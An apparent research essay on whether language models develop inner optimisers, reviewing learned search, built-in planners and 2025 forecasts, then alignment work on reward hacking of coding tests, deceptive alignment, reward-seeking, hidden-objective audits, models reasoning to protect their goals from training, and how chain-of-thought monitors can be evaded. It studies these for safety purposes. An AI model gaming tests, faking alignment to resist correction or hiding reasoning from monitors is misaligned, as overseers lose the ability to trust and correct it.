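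This resembles deleting part of the written record in the 24 puzzle, and these models clearly need their record. The amount of reasoning also matters more when the record is lost. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With its reasoning kept, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. It is less certain what the record contains. The model needs it as a memory if it is mainly a list of the game's rules, but for a search if it includes plans and theories that the model has rejected.

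Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent illustrates the second possibility. It proposes candidate theories about a game's rules, tests each with a few actions, and records in its own files which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics card, and its weights didn't change in response to the test games, yet the agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The programmer set up the routine, but the model has to generate the theories and interpret the results.

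### What the failure of tree search suggests

Before reasoning models, researchers tried to improve language models by adding the kind of search that had worked for board games. In Monte Carlo tree search, for example, a program explores possible continuations, estimates how promising each is, and spends more time on the better ones. According to a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, these attempts had only modest success. Rewarding models for correct final answers then worked much better.

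Part of the difficulty is the number of options. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead gives about 1.5 million possible lines. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10²⁰ possibilities, and four tokens may be only three words. A program can search over whole sentences or reasoning steps instead, but it then has to evaluate unfinished arguments, and nobody has a way to do that as reliably as programs evaluate chess positions.

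A model that searches in its own chain of thought can decide for itself where an alternative is worth considering. It can also learn from a failed attempt, which isn't possible when attempts are independent. Suppose 100 possible approaches fall into ten families of ten, and only one approach works. Twenty independent guesses have about an 18% chance of finding it. A model that can tell from a failed attempt whether to rule out the rest of its family will always find it within 19 attempts, because it needs at most nine to rule out the wrong families and ten to search the right one.

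Learned search therefore predicts that one long attempt should beat many short ones that use the same total number of tokens, especially on problems where failures are informative. It also predicts that models will repeat mistakes if an experimenter erases the record of them. Imitation alone doesn't predict either result so clearly, although a model that has imitated good human problem-solving might show both. If good results came mostly from sampling the model repeatedly from outside, many short attempts should do about as well as one long one.

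The success of plain reinforcement learning fits the learned-search explanation but doesn't prove it, because reward may instead have made each step more reliable, so that models needed less search of any kind. The replayed routes in Botos and colleagues' games show that a model can find a solution and mention a better one without choosing between them.

The results make it unlikely that a search hidden in a single forward pass explains most of the long reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer immediately, while the best public models reach 27 hours when they can write and use tools. The tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the reasoning happens across many passes. The most plausible explanation is that models learned ways of solving problems from people, reinforcement learning made those methods,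 including some searching in text, more dependable, and outside checks removed many of the remaining errors. We can't tell from the experiments so far how much each contributes.

### Designs with a planner built in

Developers who want a system that plans could build the planner themselves, instead of hoping that training will produce one. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, did this for simulated robots and simple navigation. Their system, RP1, starts with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a series of actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how many steps would remain to the goal at the end of a plan. A third network, the planner, then revises the plan:

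$$a_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}\big(a_k+f_\theta(a_k,v_k,g_k)\big).$$

Here $a_k$ is the current plan, $v_k$ is the critic's estimate for where it leads, and $g_k$ describes how small changes to each action would alter that estimate. The learned function $f_\theta$ proposes a change to the plan, and clipping keeps the actions within a permitted range. The planner gets information about the task only through $v_k$ and $g_k$, so it has to learn how to improve plans because it can't memorise which action suits which situation.

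RP1 matched or beat most other planners while simulating only 9 plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest rival. In one task, an agent had to go through a doorway to reach a goal that might be just behind a wall. Over 100 steps with one of the world models, RP1 succeeded 99.3% of the time. The rival, which repeatedly samples many plans and moves towards the best, succeeded 13.3% of the time when it measured progress by simple distance and 73% when it used RP1's critic. Much of RP1's advantage therefore came from better evaluation, and the rest from better revisions.

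RP1 is a clearer example of an optimiser than anything yet found in a language model, because its designers wrote the loop and know which part contains the objective. It is also far narrower. Its planner has to be retrained for each new world model, and nobody has a world model that would let it plan in mathematics or office work.

The human comparison study also tested two systems with built-in planners. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and plans with a tree search. EMPA, designed to resemble human learning, forms theories about a game's rules and simulates plans using its current best theory. After learning a game, EfficientZero won in a median of 40 steps and EMPA in 34, both close to the human figure. But EfficientZero needed far more practice than people, and EMPA started with a hand-written catalogue of the kinds of rule a game might have. Even with this catalogue, EMPA solved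 64% of levels, about the same as the best language model. The language models seem to have planned less well but made up for it with broad knowledge that nobody had to write by hand.

Byrnes expects the most capable systems to work more like the brain, planning with a learned model of the world while their weights keep changing. If so, something like an inner optimiser would be part of the design, and it would matter less whether scaled-up language models develop one.

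### How the forecasts of 2025 have held up

In 2025, the Epoch AI essay predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at abstract problems whose answers are easy to verify. It gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems, meaning that it could prove or disprove statements within 30 days more reliably than any individual mathematician. Nobody has run that exact comparison, but the Riemann proof came a year before the deadline, which makes the forecast look good and perhaps too cautious.

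The essay predicted that reliable agents for ordinary computer work would arrive much later than excellent mathematical reasoning, because most jobs lack both suitable training data and quick feedback. That prediction has held up fairly well, since the models that helped with the hardest problems in mathematics still fell short of Hong's employee standard in November 2026. The essay also called it doubtful that reasoning models would automate all of AI research within a few years, and METR's results on judgement are consistent with that so far.

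Other sceptics' predictions have held up less well. One forum participant argued that if language models were ever going to act as agents, GPT-4 would already have shown signs of it, and that later models had only become sharper versions of the same thing. That claim is hard to reconcile with models that can finish day-long tasks. Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but has since dropped the word because chess programs also keep improving without becoming good at anything else. Byrnes now claims only that language models will never match people in some abilities, which is more defensible but harder to test soon.

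### How far away is a different design?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues, against some sceptics, that human-level intelligence need not be a long way off even if language models can't reach it, because the next step may be no bigger than steps the field has already taken. A new design would probably still use neural networks and deep learning. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics, mostly object to the later developments of transformers and language models.

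Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than *y* further years is

$$\frac{t}{t+y}.$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so an equally important advance has an even chance of appearing within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has an even chance of appearing within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

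The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer-sized advance, so it supports long delays as well as short ones. The only information about AI it uses is a single date. Alexander thinks it may overestimate the wait, because far more people now work in the field and AI systems increasingly help them.

Alexander's point about computing power seems stronger. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up. Now that they have, they could train a promising new design at full size almost immediately. This assumes that the new design would run well on the same hardware, which isn't certain for a system that changes its weights continually. If it does, human-like AI could arrive almost as soon even if the hypothesis about language models is false.

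## What would an inner optimiser mean for alignment?

A model that searches tends to bring about the outcomes its search scores highly. Training shapes this scoring only indirectly, because it rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An inner optimiser could therefore be very capable and still optimise for something its developers never intended.

### Red doors and passing tests

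Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and the door is red in every training maze. An agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things, so the reward doesn't favour either. Training on more mazes would change this only if some had doors of another colour, such as blue, because the agent that seeks red things would then start to lose reward.

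Suppose the developers put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red vase. If it reliably goes to the door in mazes like this, it is robustly aligned. If it goes to the vase, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning its goal matched the training objective in the training mazes but not elsewhere. The agent might instead wander, having learned nothing that generalises. The agent that goes to the vase is more worrying than the one that wanders, because it is still just as good at navigating mazes.

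For a coding model trained with RLVR, a working program is like the door and passing the tests is like the colour red. If the training tests were thorough, only working programs would pass, and the model could learn to aim for either goal. The difference would show later, when a user's tests were weak or the model could edit the test file. A model that aimed for working code would have no reason to exploit either situation.

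This is an inner alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Real coding tasks also have an outer alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and what the developers want. If the tests for a leap-year function check only 2023 and 2024, a program that stores those two answers gets full reward. It is as if some of the training mazes had given reward for touching the vase. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent frontier models cheat in ways like this, which is called reward hacking. The cheating has become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved, and has sometimes caused real-world incidents.

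When two goals earn the same reward, something else has to determine which one an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. If coding models behave similarly, test results are an obvious candidate for such a feature, since they look much the same whatever the program is for.

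### The prompt's goal, the model's own goal, or habit

A coding model might game its tests for at least three reasons, each of which calls for a different response.

- It may be searching for whatever the prompt requests. If the prompt says "make the tests pass", gaming them is a literal reading of the instruction. Developers can respond with clearer instructions, limits on who may give them, and protection against instructions hidden in files.
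- It may be searching by a stable standard of its own, such as being accepted by whatever grades it, and using the prompt only as information about how to manage that. Clearer instructions would then do little. Developers would have to find the goal and change it, and they couldn't trust good behaviour during testing. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a model that acts as if it were aligned without being so.
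- It may have no unified search, only habits that reward has strengthened, such as writing in the expected output after two failed attempts. Retraining the model in the situations that trigger the habit might be enough.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) favours a vocabulary that suits the habit explanation. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences the model's actions. Particular contexts can activate it, and it gains or loses influence as training selects for or against it. This description doesn't require a single goal behind everything the model does, although searching for ways to achieve a stable goal could itself be one very influential pattern.

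Developers could try to tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time, as with the blue door. Suppose the prompt says that the tests are faulty and only a correct program matters. A model that searches for the prompt's goal should stop gaming the tests. A model that games them out of habit might carry on, but should stop when the test software looks unfamiliar. A model with a stable goal of passing the tests should carry on in both cases, and find another method if someone blocks its usual shortcut. These predictions don't hold for a model that recognises the experiment and behaves well until it is over.

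Habits can still be dangerous. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking can generalise to deception, autonomous cyberattacks and sabotage of research. A narrow habit of special-casing test inputs shouldn't generalise that far, so if the research is right, reward sometimes strengthens something broader, though not necessarily a search.

### Would the model pursue reward itself?

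*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning generally won't want reward, though many people assume it will. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot was recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it, not thinking about the button, so training strengthens the computations it used to tidy up. Later, the robot becomes intelligent enough to work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up, so a robot that cares about tidying up would leave the button alone.

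Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot works in a room with blue walls, we have no more reason to expect it to care about reward than about blue walls. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. In the maze example, reward is another possible goal alongside doors and red objects, and we can't tell from the agent's score which of them it has learned. Turner does expect intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but as a secondary motive.

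Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward. RLVR usually works this way, so the argument applies to how RLVR changes a model's weights. But the resulting model may be able to plan. One participant in a forum discussion argued that any learner that plans with a model of the world, including a person or a language model trained on human writing, will optimise for reward if it is intelligent and knowledgeable enough. Another replied that they were human and wouldn't leave their family for a life in a machine that supplied pleasant experiences.

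That reply seems right, though incomplete. Planning lets an agent find untried ways to get reward, but the agent still needs a standard for choosing among plans, and that standard need not be reward. Language models raise a different difficulty because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner's robot acquired its goal about rubbish before it had any concept of reward. From its first training tasks, a language model may reason about what the grader will reward, and if that reasoning improves its scores, training will strengthen it. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would come too late, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

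Variety in training may make such thoughts more likely to spread. A trick for one kind of programming problem earns reward only on that kind, but asking what the grader will accept can help everywhere. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The diversity needed for reward-seeking to dominate is roughly a straight line when plotted against its initial rarity on logarithmic axes, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the diversity by some fixed factor is enough for it to still dominate. This matters because the largest training runs now use about a million environments.

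However, wanting to do what the developers intended is just as general as wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all lead a model to do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also make good motivations score better. For example, in inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits a shortcut, so a model can take it without disobeying anyone.

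A model that reward hacks, for example by storing the answers to two tests, has found an unintended solution but doesn't necessarily care about reward. In an older Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a more direct test, described in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026). They took versions of a model from different stages of RLVR and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority likes, such as its users or the law. They then measured whom each version preferred to please. When vigji tried the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, there was no sign that RLVR had made the model favour its grader. RLVR therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, although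 a negative result from one open model is weak evidence about models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

### Auditing a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective to see whether others could find it. They trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was towards recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. This looks more like a goal than a collection of habits, because training had not rewarded those other behaviours.

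Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective using the model's weights and training data, and the fourth, which had neither, did not find it.

The audit shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model doesn't admit to. But the researchers had trained that objective into the model, and the training data included documents describing it. An objective that arose by accident would leave less obvious traces. The audit also didn't establish that the model used its objective to guide a search. A commenter discussing the experiment compared the model to one following detailed instructions, except that the audited model had memorised them.

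Language models now do much of this auditing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to investigate models with unusual behaviours planted through their prompts. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half the training cases had nothing planted. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Haiku 4.5, rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6.

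A behaviour planted in a prompt is much closer to a goal the prompt supplies than to one stored in the weights. The auditor was also effective on models whose behaviours came from further training. But Rosu and Wang cite a recent benchmark in which the auditing systems that developers use in practice largely failed on models trained to resist detection.

### Reasoning about its own training

Deceptive alignment requires a model to consider how its actions will affect its training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found examples of this while reading transcripts for Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a language model from China, occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common later. It also considered what kind of agent to be in future. Nobody had tried to elicit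 this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals survive, and pursue them afterwards. Turner's robot reasoned similarly when it left the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cared about. An agent that protects its current goals may avoid becoming a reward optimiser, but it may also resist correction.

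These examples don't show that GLM-5.3 has a stable goal of its own. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model's reasoning grew out of elaborate thinking about graders and reward during reinforcement learning. To show that a model has such a goal, researchers would need to find it protecting the same thing across many unrelated tasks, including some where doing so lowered its reward.

### Measuring what training favours

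Arguments about which motives training will favour have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures make bad traits spread, so that developers can deal with the cause.

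An invented example shows why the cause of a change in behaviour matters. A model writes 50 long answers, of which 60% are correct, and 50 short ones, of which 20% are correct. It mentions the grader in 40% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones, but this doesn't affect whether they are correct. Answers that mention the grader are still correct more often than the rest (52% against 36%), because more of them are long. If training then makes every answer long, mentions of the grader will rise from 25% of answers to 40%, even though thinking about the grader never helped. Someone who saw only the rise might conclude that training had rewarded an interest in the grader.

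*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate method that borrows from population genetics. It predicts how a behaviour will spread from two measurements made before reinforcement learning: how often the behaviour occurs and how much better than the alternatives it scores. In each batch of training, a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to produce it, rises by

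$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A,$$

where π is the fraction of answers that contain the behaviour, $\bar A$ is the average relative score of those answers, and κη is a constant for the training method.

Suppose answers with the behaviour score one standard deviation above the rest. Relative scores average zero within a group, so $\bar A$ is 1 − π, and the increase is proportional to π(1 − π). That is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do, so the same score gap has about 25 times the effect in the second case. A rare bad behaviour could therefore look harmless for much of training and then spread quickly.

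The report found that behaviours relevant to alignment were already detectable before reinforcement learning, but that training could greatly change how often they occurred. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning often strengthens abilities a model already has.

Measurements like these are easiest to apply to habits, because researchers can count how often a habit appears. A stable goal is harder to measure, since it might lead to flattery in one task and gaming the tests in another. If a model behaved well to protect its goal from training, its bad traits would appear to become rarer.

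### What overseers can see

When a model searches in its chain of thought, overseers can read the options it considered and the reasons it gave for rejecting them. For example, a coding model might write that the tests cover only two years and then decide whether to exploit that gap. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that models in coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and even look for one.

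Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal what it is aiming for. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, one model sometimes reasoned very elaborately about how it would be graded. The researchers then struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also recognise a safety test but misjudge what it rewards. For example, it might follow a dangerous instruction because it thinks the test is about obedience.

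Developers can also make the text less informative by acting on what they read. If an automated monitor penalises every hack it detects, training can favour hacks that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT to avoid this. When the monitor flags a hack, training updates only a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove afterwards. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the task. They used only small models and simple monitors, and it isn't clear that a stable goal would collect in the removable parameters as neatly as a habit of cheating.

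When a search runs in the activations, overseers see only its result unless they can interpret the network. The Sokoban studies show that this is possible, since researchers tracked competing routes inside the network and changed which one it chose. But that network was tiny, and its plans corresponded to squares on a board. Nobody has a comparable map for a search over ways to write a program or deceive a reader. Activations do have one advantage over text as evidence, because training that penalises suspicious text can teach a model to write differently but puts less direct pressure on it to disguise its internal representations, provided that developers don't also penalise what their probes detect.

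A model would currently probably have to write out at least part of its plan for an elaborate deception, because GPT-6 Astra can link only about four or five facts before its first word. A simple deception, such as recognising a test and giving the expected answer, might need no written reasoning. Designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next would allow longer plans that overseers can't read.
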